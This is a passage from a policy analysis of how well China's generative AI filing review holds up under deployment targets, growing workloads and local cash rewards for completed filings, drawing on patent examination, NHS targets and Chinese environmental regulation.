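Ambulance services, for instance, had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their times, and graphs of the altered records showed a spike at eight minutes. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

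The targets also appear to have done a lot of good. By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't use the rating system, 10%, 16% and 22% of those on the lists had waited that long. Bevan and Hood accepted that the reported gains were dramatic but said nobody knew how far gaming had offset them. According to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a case study of Bevan's research by his own university, LSE, the approach worked because it focused managers on waiting times. The same focus could also have led to the eye patients losing their follow-up visits.

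Companies and officials could game AI review in similar ways. A company writes most of its own test questions and needs 90% acceptable answers, so it can choose easier questions instead of making its model safer. An office that wants more filings could encourage a company to split one product into several. A province that completes 100 filings this year may hesitate to complete 150 if it expects its superiors to make 150 the new minimum.

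### Who the reviewer works for

A reviewer can resist these pressures more easily if the people who want the target met don't control the reviewer's budget and career. According to Bevan and Hood, the bodies that supervised Soviet factories depended on the same production figures as the factories did. The supervisors therefore tolerated false reporting and sometimes encouraged it.

China's environmental regulators had a milder version of this problem. As Shen explains in *Local Governance in China*, a city's environmental protection bureau answered to both the provincial bureau and the city government, and the city supplied much of its money. The bureaus tended to side with the city. Some also got part of their income from fees that polluters paid, a practice staff called "consuming pollution levies", so closing a dirty factory could reduce the bureau's income. A later reform moved control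 of the bureaus to a higher level of government.

Provincial internet offices may be in the same position as the environmental bureaus when they test AI services, depending on who funds the offices and who appraises their directors. Evidence about the bureaus can't show whether this is so. A national review after the provincial one should help either way, as long as the national reviewers do their own testing and don't have to meet the same targets.

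### A worked example of workload

Review could also get worse without anyone changing their priorities. If a target brings in more applications and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have less time for each one.

The numbers in this example are invented. A review office has 400 days of staff time a month, and one application in ten is for an unsafe product. If reviewers spend t days on an unsafe product, they miss the fault with probability e^(−t/10), so each extra day reduces the chance of a miss by less than the day before.

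In a quiet month, companies send in 20 applications, 2 of them unsafe. Each gets 20 days of review, reviewers miss a fault 13.5% of the time, and on average about 0.3 unsafe products pass. Then a deployment target brings in 80 applications, 8 of them unsafe. Each gets 5 days, the chance of a miss rises to 61%, and on average about 4.9 unsafe products pass. Four times as many applications lead to about eighteen times as many unsafe approvals.

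Outsiders might not notice that the safety check had weakened. If the office approves every safe product, its approval rate rises only from 91% to 96%, and a minister could easily take that as a sign that companies were preparing better.

The office has several ways to respond to the 80 applications:

| Response | Days of review for each application | Unsafe products that eventually pass | Extra wait |
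|---|---|---|---|
| Same staff, equal time for all | 5 | 4.9 | none |
| Same staff, sorted by risk | 16 for the riskiest 20, 1.3 for the rest | 3.0 | none |
| Twice the staff, equal time for all | 10 | 2.9 | none |
| Four times the staff, equal time for all | 20 | 1.1 | none |
| Same staff, with a queue | 20 | 1.1 | up to three months |

The second row assumes that staff can pick out 20 applications that contain 6 of the 8 unsafe products. They spend 320 days on those and the remaining 80 days on the other 60 applications. This works almost as well as doubling the staff, at no extra cost, but the sorting has to be accurate. If the priority group held only 2 of the 8, as a random choice would give, about 5.7 unsafe products would pass, more than if the staff had spent equal time on every application.

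China's filing system already sends many apps that call a filed model to the lighter registration route. This saves a lot of testing time, but whether the underlying model has been filed is only a rough guide to how dangerous the finished product is.

Queuing applications maintains the standard of review but slows approval. This works for a single surge, but if 80 applications arrived every month, the queue would grow by 60. After half a year, a new applicant would wait 18 months, and nine in ten of the products in the queue would be safe. Officials with a deployment target would then have a respectable argument for shortening the tests.

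Hiring reviewers avoids this, though the office has to find and train them. It may well be worth the money. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports an estimate that giving American patent examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in application and litigation costs. The office could also reduce the number of applications. A summary from The Hamilton Project, a US policy programme, describes a proposal to limit how many times someone can apply to patent the same invention.

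Patent examination provides good evidence that time pressure affects real reviewers. American examiners get less time for each application as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. When an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. The European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application, were less likely to grant patents for the same inventions.

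American patent law makes this result stronger than it might be elsewhere, because an examiner who can't give a reason to reject an application has to grant it. Running out of time therefore favours the applicant. In China's full generative AI filing, the company gets no filing number until officials accept the filing, so a shortage of time causes delay instead. An overloaded Chinese office might therefore let a queue build up first, and make its tests less thorough only when someone demanded that it clear the queue. The older algorithm filing, which has a limit of 30 working days, is closer to the American arrangement.

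### When the check should hold

If officials face serious consequences for missing a safety target, it can compete with a growth target. In late 2005, China's central government made cuts in sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, a main criterion for judging mayors and city Party secretaries. Chen, Li and Lu (2018) found in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* that this significantly reduced emissions but also lowered economic growth. That trade-off may not be inevitable. *Target-setting, political incentives, and the tricky trade-off between economic development and environmental protection*, which covers Chinese cities from 2001 to 2010, concludes that growth and clean air tend to stop conflicting once environmental results count in officials' appraisals.

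Even then, officials do what the target requires and may stop there. In *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, Cao, Weng and colleagues studied Chinese cities that had to reach a set number of days with acceptable air each year. When a city met its target before the end of the year, its air immediately got worse. When a city could no longer meet the target, its air improved, apparently because officials were more likely to be punished if they missed it by more. Both effects occurred mostly in cities whose party secretaries had come from elsewhere. Air quality was steadier under secretaries who had risen within the city, perhaps because they cared about the place. Cao and colleagues also cite research showing that officials were stricter with polluters just upstream of water monitoring stations than with those just downstream, whose waste the stations couldn't detect.

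A veto target for AI harm would have the same limits. It would protect people only from harms that somebody records, and nobody takes daily readings of bad advice from chatbots. Severe penalties also give officials a reason to hide accidents. Birney notes that one official's failure can bring penalties for colleagues too, which gives them a reason to help falsify reports.

Independent reviewers can solve part of this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some measurements without warning. In the second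 year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to report such a reading, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Chinese AI companies likewise assess their own services or have an interest in the result, so unannounced repeat tests would be sensible there too.

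A government could also count a product towards the deployment target only after it had passed review. Officials in charge of the rollout would then want the review office to have enough staff. The State Council set no such condition for its 70% target. Such a rule would need independent reviewers. It could backfire if the rollout officials controlled them, since the easiest way to raise the count would be to pass everything.

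Finally, officials would probably protect a review if the risk of an accident threatened their careers more than a delay did. In the workload example, giving all 80 applications equal time lets through about 3.8 more unsafe products than a queue does. If each had a 5% chance of causing an accident that officials were blamed for, rushing would add about 0.19 such accidents on average. An official who cared only about their career would therefore rush unless an accident would harm it more than about five times as much as the delay.

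A single death might easily meet that condition, but slow or scattered harm probably wouldn't. City Party secretaries spent a median of four years in the job, according to Shen's data on 781 of them between 2000 and 2010. Harm that takes longer than that to appear will usually be a successor's problem, while adoption figures are reported every year.

### Telling the causes apart

These explanations overlap, but they predict different things about AI review:

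| If this is the cause | One would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Effort moves to the measured task | Offices that both promote and review AI move staff and money out of testing, while offices that only review do not |
| Officials neglect vague orders | Paperwork stays complete and political tests stay strict, but tests of accuracy get shorter |
| People game the number | Scores bunch just above the pass mark, and filings jump just before a deadline or come from split products |
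| The reviewer answers to the target's owner | Provinces with more ambitious targets pass similar products more readily, and national reviewers find more faults in their files |
| Reviewers have too much work | Review time falls wherever applications outgrow staff, even in places with no target, and recovers after hiring |

Faster approvals alone would be consistent with most of these rows, but also with companies having learned what the regulator wants and submitting better products. Surprise tests of services that have already passed could distinguish these explanations, because products that had really improved would pass again.

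## How has the filing review held up as filings have multiplied?

The CAC accepted about 67 generative AI services a month in September and October 2026, more than four times its pace in early 2024. But it's hard to tell whether officials still test each service as carefully as they used to, because the CAC publishes its acceptances and almost nothing about how it reached them. The available evidence suggests it has coped partly by letting more products use the lighter registration route. It's unclear whether officials have also shortened the full review.

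### From one a day to three

The CAC had accepted 64 services by December 2023, about four months after the generative AI rules took effect. The total reached 188 by August 2024 and 302 by that December. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) cites a CAC report for all three figures. Bit Wise gave a similar August total of 190. The CAC accepted another 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

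| End of | Total filings | Total registrations | New filings a month | New registrations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | – | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – | 16 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | 29 | – |
| March 2025 | 346 | – | 15 | – |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 | 31 | 21 |
| August 2025 | 538 | 263 | 50 | 15 |
| October 2025 | 611 | 306 | 37 | 22 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 69 | 65 |
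| February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 24 | 23 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 36 | 25 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 60 | 34 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 62 | 67 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 67 | 112 |

Each monthly figure is an average over the months since the previous available total. All of the numbers originally come from the CAC. For 2025, the totals up to October are from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), the industry report *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025) and GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). For 2026, they are from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its entry for March and April, Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the CAC notice that added 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October.

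Adding the new filings in each 2026 notice to the previous total gives exactly the new total, so the CAC evidently doesn't subtract services that have closed. The 1,245 figure therefore counts every service that has ever completed a filing, and fewer are probably still running. For registrations, the totals imply 43 new ones in autumn 2025, but GMT8 Press reported 35.

The pace is also uneven. It was highest in November and December 2025, then fell by almost two-thirds over the next two months. The previous winter had a similar pattern. The Lunar New Year holiday explains some of the drop, but the peak before it is harder to explain. Officials write annual reports and companies close their budgets at the end of the year, and either could create a deadline that makes results bunch together.

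Provinces announce their filings in batches too. Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that Guangdong announced 36 new filings on 24 November, less than two weeks after announcing 3. A batch of that size can noticeably shift a two-month figure, so comparing the same months in different years is safer. On that basis, filings rose by 82% from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026, while registrations rose about fivefold.

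Filings were growing at least as fast before the State Council launched AI Plus and its national targets at the end of August 2025. The CAC accepted roughly 188 services in the first year of the rules and 350 in the 12 months before the launch, an increase of 86%. In the 12 months after the launch it accepted 574, up 64%. The timing makes AI Plus an obvious possible cause of the later growth, but companies had commercial reasons to launch products anyway. According to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）*, the number of people using generative AI in China roughly doubled in the first half of 2025, from 249 million to 515 million.

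The rise in registrations is more plausibly an effect of the targets, because it was steepest in the second half of 2026. But the timing also fits other explanations. Building an app on someone else's model takes few resources, and each newly filed model gives developers another one to build on.

### Can the reviewers keep up?

In the spring of 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings. The CAC was then accepting fewer than one service each working day, and it now accepts about three. The workload depends on how long the official tests take, which the CAC doesn't disclose.

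If officials read 1,000 answers for each service, the minimum in a company's own test, and spent a minute on each, one service would take about 17 hours, or two working days. At 67 services a month, that would require six or seven full-time readers, or about 20 if every service went through three rounds. China can easily find 20 readers. But if a team of five experts spent three weeks testing each model for dangerous abilities, the same 67 services a month would require about 240 specialists.

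This suggests that the CAC could have kept up its content checks at today's volume with modest hiring, while deep technical testing of every service would be a much bigger job. It also makes the lawyer's report from 2024 more informative, because if the CAC was struggling at a quarter of today's pace, either its team was very small or its tests took much longer than this.

The CAC has loosened an overloaded review before. In the spring of 2024 it relaxed its security assessments for companies sending data abroad, largely by exempting many transfers. Bit Wise noted that the CAC did this partly because it couldn't get through the applications. Saving thorough review for high-risk AI models would follow the same pattern. That August, the head of the CAC promised to simplify AI filing and reduce its cost, but he also promised better standards for grading risks, testing security and responding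 to emergencies.

Registrations rose from about 37% of newly accepted products in September and October 2025 to 63% a year later. Local offices handle them, so they don't add to the queue for national testing. If all 955 registered products had needed a full filing, the CAC would have had to accept about 77% more services than it did, although some developers would probably have given up instead.

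The lighter check saves work, but it weakens safety review if a risky app gets only that check or a local office wrongly lets a product use it. The CAC doesn't report how often either happens.

The outside testing agencies that some lawyers mentioned in 2024 may also have helped, by letting the CAC expand without hiring more officials. It would help to know how the CAC pays them, since an agency paid for each completed filing would have a reason to be lenient that one paid a fixed fee wouldn't.

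The workload is also concentrated in a few places. Beijing had 216 of the country's 796 filings at the end of February 2026, and Guangdong had 266 by late November. A province with few filings may have plenty of time for each one but little practice at testing them.

The one clear figure on processing times also comes from Beijing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported from a city press conference that one-on-one guidance for companies had cut the average filing time from four months to two. The city said it had helped file 54 models and register 43 products.

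Most of a filing's duration may have nothing to do with testing, so the fall in the average from four months to two doesn't necessarily mean that the review was halved. In a four-month filing, for example, officials might spend ten days testing the model while the company spends most of the rest correcting its documents and retraining. If an adviser helped the company avoid one round of corrections, the filing could take two months with little or no reduction in testing. It is also unclear whether the average covers all of Beijing's applicants or only those that received help, and whether it includes companies that were still waiting.

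The guidance could improve safety, because a company that learns early what officials expect can fix its model before filing. But the city's internet office is also the first body to review a filing, and officials who have spent weeks helping a company prepare may find it awkward to send the product back. The national review provides some protection against this.

### The rules that softened in 2023

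The CAC had already relaxed its written requirements for generative AI once, between the draft rules of April 2023 and the final version that July. The drafters dropped the word "before" and the proposed fine, and softened three other points.

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and uses closed to the public | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
| Output that the law no longer allows | Retrain the model within three months | No three-month limit, and other ways of filtering are acceptable |
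| False information | Prevent it | Increase transparency and reduce harmful falsehoods |

Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* attributes much of this to the government's "pro-growth stance". It notes that the final text adopted suggestions from scholars and companies, and that the drafters added articles to encourage innovation, including one on sharing computing resources. In this account, China's leaders wanted to keep control of information without falling behind the United States in AI.

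The argument is persuasive for the exemptions and the retraining deadline, which would have cost companies money. It is weaker for the change on false information, which even a regulator with no interest in growth would have had to make. The draft's requirement was impossible to meet because no developer knew how to stop a language model from ever making things up. Asia Society also explains the change this way.

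AI Plus came two years later, so it can't have caused any of this. But this does show that economic aims could influence the CAC's rules even without a percentage target. The softer text came with tougher testing in practice, so the wording of the rules is a poor guide to how strict the review is.

The exemptions of 2023, the relaxation on data exports and the growth of registration all meant that fewer activities had to go through the full procedure, but none required officials to test a model less thoroughly. If the CAC comes under more pressure before 2027, it may well narrow the scope of the review again before it shortens the tests, especially the political ones. The CAC can defend a published exemption as policy, but a tester who skips half the questions has no such defence if something goes wrong.

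### What faster acceptance could mean

The simplest explanation for the rising number of filings is that more companies are applying. If the CAC had added staff or outside testers in proportion, the review itself need not have changed. But the time for each filing seems to have fallen in Beijing, which could be for any of several reasons.

Clearer standards are one possible reason for the faster pace. In 2024 China issued national standards on the security of AI services. Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, described them as a reference for both the authorities and companies. If both work from the same list, filings should need fewer rounds of correction. The current standard took effect in November 2025, as the pace peaked, but the pace then fell to 24 a month under the same standard, so the standard can't be the main reason for the peak.

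Applicants have also gained experience with the review. Some have filed several products, and many can now hire advisers who have been through the procedure before. This is good for safety if companies have learned to build better models, but less so if they have mostly learned which questions officials ask. A model trained to handle those questions might pass quickly and still fail when a user words something differently.

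Officials could also have started testing less. The reports of overload in 2024 and the general theory about measurable and unmeasurable work both make this plausible, but there is no direct evidence of it. No lawyer or official has publicly described tests getting shorter, and the CAC has not identified any filed service that it should have rejected.

The published data don't show which of these explanations is right, because they cover only acceptances. Two review offices that each accept 67 services a month would publish the same number, even if the first received 70 applications and sent back 3, while the second received 130 and sent back 63, many of which returned later with a better model. The first office may have excellent applicants or careless reviewers, and the second may be strict or disorganised.

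A published refusal rate would help show whether applicants have improved or the review has become less strict, but it would be hard to define because companies can keep resubmitting. The number of rounds per filing, the hours officials spent testing and the number of applicants that gave up would be more useful. If rounds fell while testing hours held steady, that would suggest better applicants. A fall in testing hours would be more worrying, unless the testing tools had improved.

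Problems after launch could also show that the review has weakened. By July 2026, the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules in the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (植德) in its monthly bulletin. That is almost nine times the number of products that had completed a filing or registration by the end of June, so most of them can't have been through either procedure. If the CAC published how many of the 14,000 had filing numbers and when they received them, outsiders could check whether recently accepted services break the rules more often than older ones. A campaign this large may also leave officials less time to review filings.

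### When the review holds up a launch

AI's rapid spread might weaken the filing review, but the review can also slow that spread. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that only about 45% had completed a filing, according to Bit Wise, which leaves about 168 without one.

Not all of those 168 models were waiting for review. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 models and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had been filed, that leaves about 108 unfiled models from other developers. Some of these developers probably sold only to businesses, some may have abandoned their models, and others were waiting. The 45% figure therefore suggests that a filing was far from automatic in 2024, but it doesn't measure how many products the review delayed.

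Some companies might also avoid the wait by concentrating on business customers, or launch abroad first while their filing is pending, Bit Wise suggested. If they turned to business customers, the review would have moved AI to a less closely checked part of the economy instead of slowing it down. If Beijing's average of two months is right, the wait wouldn't stop many ordinary chatbots from reaching the market before the end of 2027.

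Apple waited much longer. It began releasing Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024. More than 20 months later, on 15 July 2026, the CAC announced that the service had completed its filing in China, according to Sina's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026). In October, Apple's Tim Cook said in Shanghai that China had approved the features, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

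The CAC probably did not cause all of the delay. Apple also needed local partners, and Tate (2026) named Baidu and Alibaba in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. US-China relations may also have contributed. The filing date shows when the review ended, but not when it began or how often officials asked for changes.

The CAC didn't let Apple's Chinese competitors complete this filing any earlier. It announced seven phone services together, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi, vivo and Samsung, and all seven had filing dates in July 2026. But several of these companies had been selling phones with AI features in China for years, so Apple had more to lose from a late filing date.

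A filing for phones didn't cover Apple's other devices either. Apple Intelligence completed a further filing for tablets and laptops only in November, almost four months after the first, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The review for those devices therefore lasted into the second year of AI Plus.

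## What changes when local governments pay for completed filings?

Several Chinese cities and districts pay companies that complete a filing with the CAC. These rewards encourage companies to go through review, but the governments paying them also like to report high numbers of filed models. Other places subsidise a customer's AI bill only if the CAC has accepted the model. This gives local officials less reason to hurry any particular company through review.

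### What the policies pay

In December 2025, Chongqing's Commission of Economy and Information Technology and four other city departments promised 500,000 yuan (about $72,000) to any company that completes its first generative AI filing. The offer, which runs until the end of 2027, came less than two weeks after the city set its goal of 70% penetration by the end of 2026. But it is a minor item among 18 measures for the software industry, which also include 20 million yuan for a software company whose workforce passes 10,000 for the first time.

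Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, has offered more. The trade news site Laoyaoba reproduced the district's rules, which date from June, probably 2024. A company could receive up to 1 million yuan for its first generative AI filing and up to 200,000 yuan for its first algorithm filing. A company that completed both received only the larger amount. The city and the district split the cost equally.

In Haizhu, a company with either kind of filing could also claim up to half of its spending on running or optimising models, to a maximum of 1.5 million yuan a year. A company without a filing needed annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan to qualify. So for a small company, the algorithm filing, which is mostly paperwork, could be worth far more than the 200,000 yuan reward. These amounts may have changed, because Haizhu adopted new AI subsidy rules in March 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's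 *State aid to support the application of large-scale artificial intelligence models* (2026).

Hangzhou's city government, Shenzhen's Longgang district and Beijing's "sub-centre", a new administrative district in the east of the capital, have written similar offers:

| Place | Payment in yuan | What earns it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chongqing | 500,000 | A company's first generative AI filing | In force to the end of 2027 |
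| Haizhu, Guangzhou | Up to 1 million, or 200,000 | A first generative AI filing, or a first algorithm filing | New rules since March 2026 |
| Hangzhou | Up to 500,000 | A generative AI filing, with the amount based on testing and related costs | In force to the end of 2027 |
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 2 million each | Ten advanced industry models that complete the national procedure | 2024 text with the start date left blank |
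| Beijing sub-centre | Up to 1 million, or 200,000 | A new generative AI filing, or a new algorithm filing, for a product that also works well in use | Draft of October 2025 |

Baiyun, another Guangzhou district, may also belong in the table. Its policy summary, *Baiyun unveils new policy to support AI industry* (2026), promises up to 1 million yuan for "significant milestones in generative AI and deep synthesis services". Generative AI and deep synthesis are the two filing categories, but the summary doesn't mention filings.

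Rewards are therefore fairly common in China's main AI centres, but not universal. Shanghai's industry commission offered no filing reward in its July 2025 package of AI subsidies, and neither did Xiamen's city government in February 2026. There doesn't seem to be a national list of these schemes, so it's hard to say what share of China's cities offer rewards.

### Filings as achievements and as goals

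Local governments also cite filings as evidence of progress. 上海市科学技术委员会, Shanghai's science commission, listed 137 filed models among the city's AI results for 2025. Beijing's leaders told the city's legislature in early 2026 that it had more filed models than anywhere else in China, according to 环球网's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026). In a draft of Chongqing's five-year AI plan, the city's planning commission counted 7 filed services and 6 registered ones among its successes.

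National publications use the numbers in the same way. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* gives the filing total in a passage on the "abundant achievements" of Chinese AI. 人民日报 (2025), the Communist Party's main newspaper, took the growing number of filings as a sign that people were using Chinese models more at work and in daily life. Both uses are defensible, since a filed model has at least passed an official test. But these totals don't include the weak products that regulators turn down.

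Local governments have set goals for the number of models, but apparently not for the number of filed models. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Launch 100 Excellent Industry-Specific LLM Products Next Year* (2024) called for three to five basic models and 100 industry models by the end of 2025. A 2025 draft plan from Hangzhou aimed for two world-class basic models and at least 25 influential industry models. A city can make progress on these goals without new filings, although a model that the public can't use may not look very successful.

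The nearest thing to a filing target comes from Haizhu district. China Daily's *Pazhou to further leverage AI big model* (2024) reported that the district's AI zone aimed to have "more than 5,000 storage algorithms" by 2026. "Storage" could be a clumsy translation of a word for filing, but it could also refer to a shared library of algorithms. 5,000 filings would be extremely ambitious for one district.

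Chongqing's final plan for 2026 to 2030 has 13 indicators, none of which is a filing count. 重庆市人民政府 classified 11 of them, including the 90% penetration rate, as "expected" targets. The other two are "binding" safety targets, which require that at most 5% of training data contain illegal information and that at least 90% of what models generate be acceptable. On paper, then, Chongqing's officials have a firmer duty to keep AI output acceptable than to spread AI.

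It is less clear that this will change what they do. The two figures closely follow pass marks in the national standard that companies already use for their security assessments. The city gives no baseline and doesn't say whose models it will measure, and a note under the table describes all 13 indicators as guidance. The earlier draft promised that every high-risk algorithm would get a compliance review by 2030, but the city left that promise out of the final plan.

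### Paying the customer instead

Beijing's model vouchers instead subsidized customers. Under 2024 rules from the city's economy and information technology bureau, companies, schools and hospitals could claim back part of what they paid for another company's large model, but only if the CAC had accepted the model's filing. For models that customers used over the internet, the city paid up to 50% of the first million yuan, 25% of the next four million and 10% of anything above that. The rates were lower for models that customers installed on their own computers. No company could receive more than 5 million yuan a year.

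A hospital that spent 3 million yuan on a filed online model could get back 500,000 yuan on the first million and another 500,000 on the other two million. The filed model would then cost it a third less than an unfiled one at the same price. The developer gets no cash for filing, but it would struggle to sell to that hospital if its model were unfiled.

Some local governments still offer vouchers only for models that have a filing. Vouchers in Beijing's economic development zone can cover half of a customer's costs, up to 5 million yuan a year. In the June 2026 round, applicants had to upload proof of the model's filing, which 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) tells them to look up on the CAC's website. Longgang offers vouchers worth up to 30% of a contract on the same condition. Shanghai set aside 300 million yuan in 2025 for vouchers capped at 50% and 5 million yuan, but its policy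 doesn't require the model to have a filing.

This condition can extend review to places where the law doesn't require it. A hospital or factory that installs a model only for its own staff is outside the generative AI rules, but to get Beijing's money it has to choose a model that officials have tested. The test was designed for public chatbots, so it provides little evidence of whether the model gives sound medical advice, but it is better than no outside check.

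The voucher office's check is also rather limited. It confirms that the model is on the CAC's list, which may not show whether the hospital has bought the version that officials tested. If the supplier fine-tunes the model on the hospital's records after the sale, the hospital can learn even less from the filing.

Vouchers and filing rewards also give local officials different incentives. A Beijing hospital can use its voucher on a filed model from anywhere in China, so the voucher scheme still works if a particular Beijing company fails its review. A filing reward succeeds only if a local company receives a filing number.

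Some local governments tie computing subsidies to filings. In a March 2025 draft, officials in Zhuhai, a city in Guangdong, proposed paying up to 50% of a company's computing costs, or up to 60% if it had completed a filing. A company that spent 10 million yuan on computing could get an extra 1 million yuan if it had filed. The higher rate would apply to all the company's subsidised computing, including any it used for models that nobody had reviewed.

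### Does a reward bring more AI under review?

A reward should persuade some companies to file that otherwise wouldn't. A small developer that sells only to businesses might be unsure whether it has to file and decide that the testing isn't worth the cost. An offer of 500,000 yuan could easily change its mind. Its filing would improve safety if officials then found faults and made the developer fix them. Chongqing started with few filings, roughly 1% of the national total, so its government had good reason to help companies that had never been through the procedure.

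A company that plans to launch a public chatbot would have to file anyway, so paying it doesn't increase the number of models under review, although the company may spend some of the money on better testing. The reward may also just change where a company files. A developer that sets up in Haizhu instead of the district next door raises Haizhu's count without adding to the national total.

The more worrying case is a company that could have used the lighter registration route. Chongqing pays for filings but not for registrations, so a developer whose app calls another company's filed model gets no reward. If the developer fine-tunes an open model and runs that instead, it has to go through the full review, and it can then claim the reward. The review would be more thorough, but it would be of a model that the developer might have had no other reason to build. The CAC's national reviewers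 would also have one more application to test.

How a government calculates the payment also affects a company's incentive to spend on testing. With a flat reward, a company that spends less on preparing its filing keeps more of the money. Hangzhou bases its payment on the company's testing and related costs, up to 500,000 yuan. If the city refunds most of those costs, another round of safety tests costs the company little until it reaches the limit. The Beijing sub-centre's condition that a product must work well in use is also sensible, but officials would need to decide what counts as working well, and they could choose having many users.

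### Would a reward make reviewers more lenient?

The reviewers don't receive this money, so a filing reward is much less dangerous than a system in which companies pay their own inspectors. The local government also has to pay for each reward. If officials do become more lenient, it will probably be because their colleagues or superiors want more filings to report.

That pressure should be strongest where the same government both pays for filings and reviews them. Chongqing ranks as a province, so its own internet office handles the first stage of review, and its industry commission pays the reward. In Guangzhou, payment and review are more separate because the city and district pay while the province tests.

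Some internet offices also help to promote AI. Hangzhou made its city internet office jointly responsible for the filing reward, although the province should run the first official test there. Shanghai's internet office was one of five bodies behind 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), which promoted large models and promised special rewards for major results. This doesn't show that either office has gone easy on a company, and an office that understands the industry may be better at finding faults. But staff at these offices both promote AI and review it, and only the promotion work produces numbers that a mayor can announce.

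The CAC makes the final decision on filings, which limits the damage these payments can do. No city can issue a filing number for a company's own model, and a company that fails the national review has to start again. This gives a provincial office a reason to be careful, because forwarding a weak application could delay the filing its government wants.

The provincial review still matters even though the CAC makes the final decision. Suppose each stage independently catches 70% of unsafe models. Then 30% pass the province and 30% of those pass the CAC, so 9% pass both. If the province becomes lenient and catches only 40%, the share that passes both rises to 18%, even though the CAC is as strict as before. The result would be worse if the CAC relied on the province's findings instead of doing its own tests. These percentages are invented, and the CAC publishes no data from which to estimate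 the real ones.

Local offices have much more control over registrations than over filings, so rewarding registrations would be riskier. Most of the known schemes pay only for filings. Longgang may be an exception, because its text uses a phrase that combines the words for filing and registration.

### What would show that a reward had lowered the standard?

A rise in filings after a city introduced a reward wouldn't show that provincial review had weakened, because the reward is meant to increase filings. Stronger evidence would be the CAC returning a larger share of that city's applications while its return rate for similar cities without a reward stayed the same. But a reward also attracts inexperienced companies, whose first attempts are likely to be worse. The CAC could separate the two explanations by checking what the provincial office had written about each rejected model. If provincial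 testers had passed models with obvious faults, the applicants' inexperience wouldn't explain why.

Unannounced tests of services that already have filing numbers would provide better evidence. The CAC could use the same new questions to test services filed before and after Chongqing's reward began, and do the same in a city that pays nothing. If Chongqing's newer services did worse than its older ones and the other city's didn't, the reward would be a likely cause. But Chongqing had only seven filings before the reward, so the comparison would have to include other places that pay.

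Companies gaming the payments would leave different traces. Chongqing and Haizhu pay for a company's first filing, so a company wouldn't earn more by splitting one product into several, but it might by setting up other companies. Investigators could look for filings by new companies that share an owner and have almost identical models. They could also look for a rush of filings shortly before the offers in Chongqing and Hangzhou expire at the end of 2027, followed by services that close soon after their companies are paid.

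Outsiders could start looking for these patterns in the CAC's public list of filed services. To go further, they would need local governments to publish which companies they paid and when, and the CAC to publish the applications it sent back.

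## Which AI systems go into use without this review?

A Chinese organisation that uses generative AI only for its own work doesn't have to file it with the CAC. A factory can use a large language model to write maintenance reports, and a planning office can use one to draft letters, before officials have tested the model. Either installation could count towards a deployment target. Government offices and hospitals began installing models in large numbers in early 2025, many of them for internal use. Some companies also offer AI to the public without filing it, which is against the rules but apparently common.

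### The exemption for private use

In the official Chinese text, Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, industry associations, schools, research institutes, cultural bodies and "relevant professional institutions" that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the domestic public". The list doesn't name government departments, but it ends with the Chinese equivalent of "etc.", which presumably covers them.

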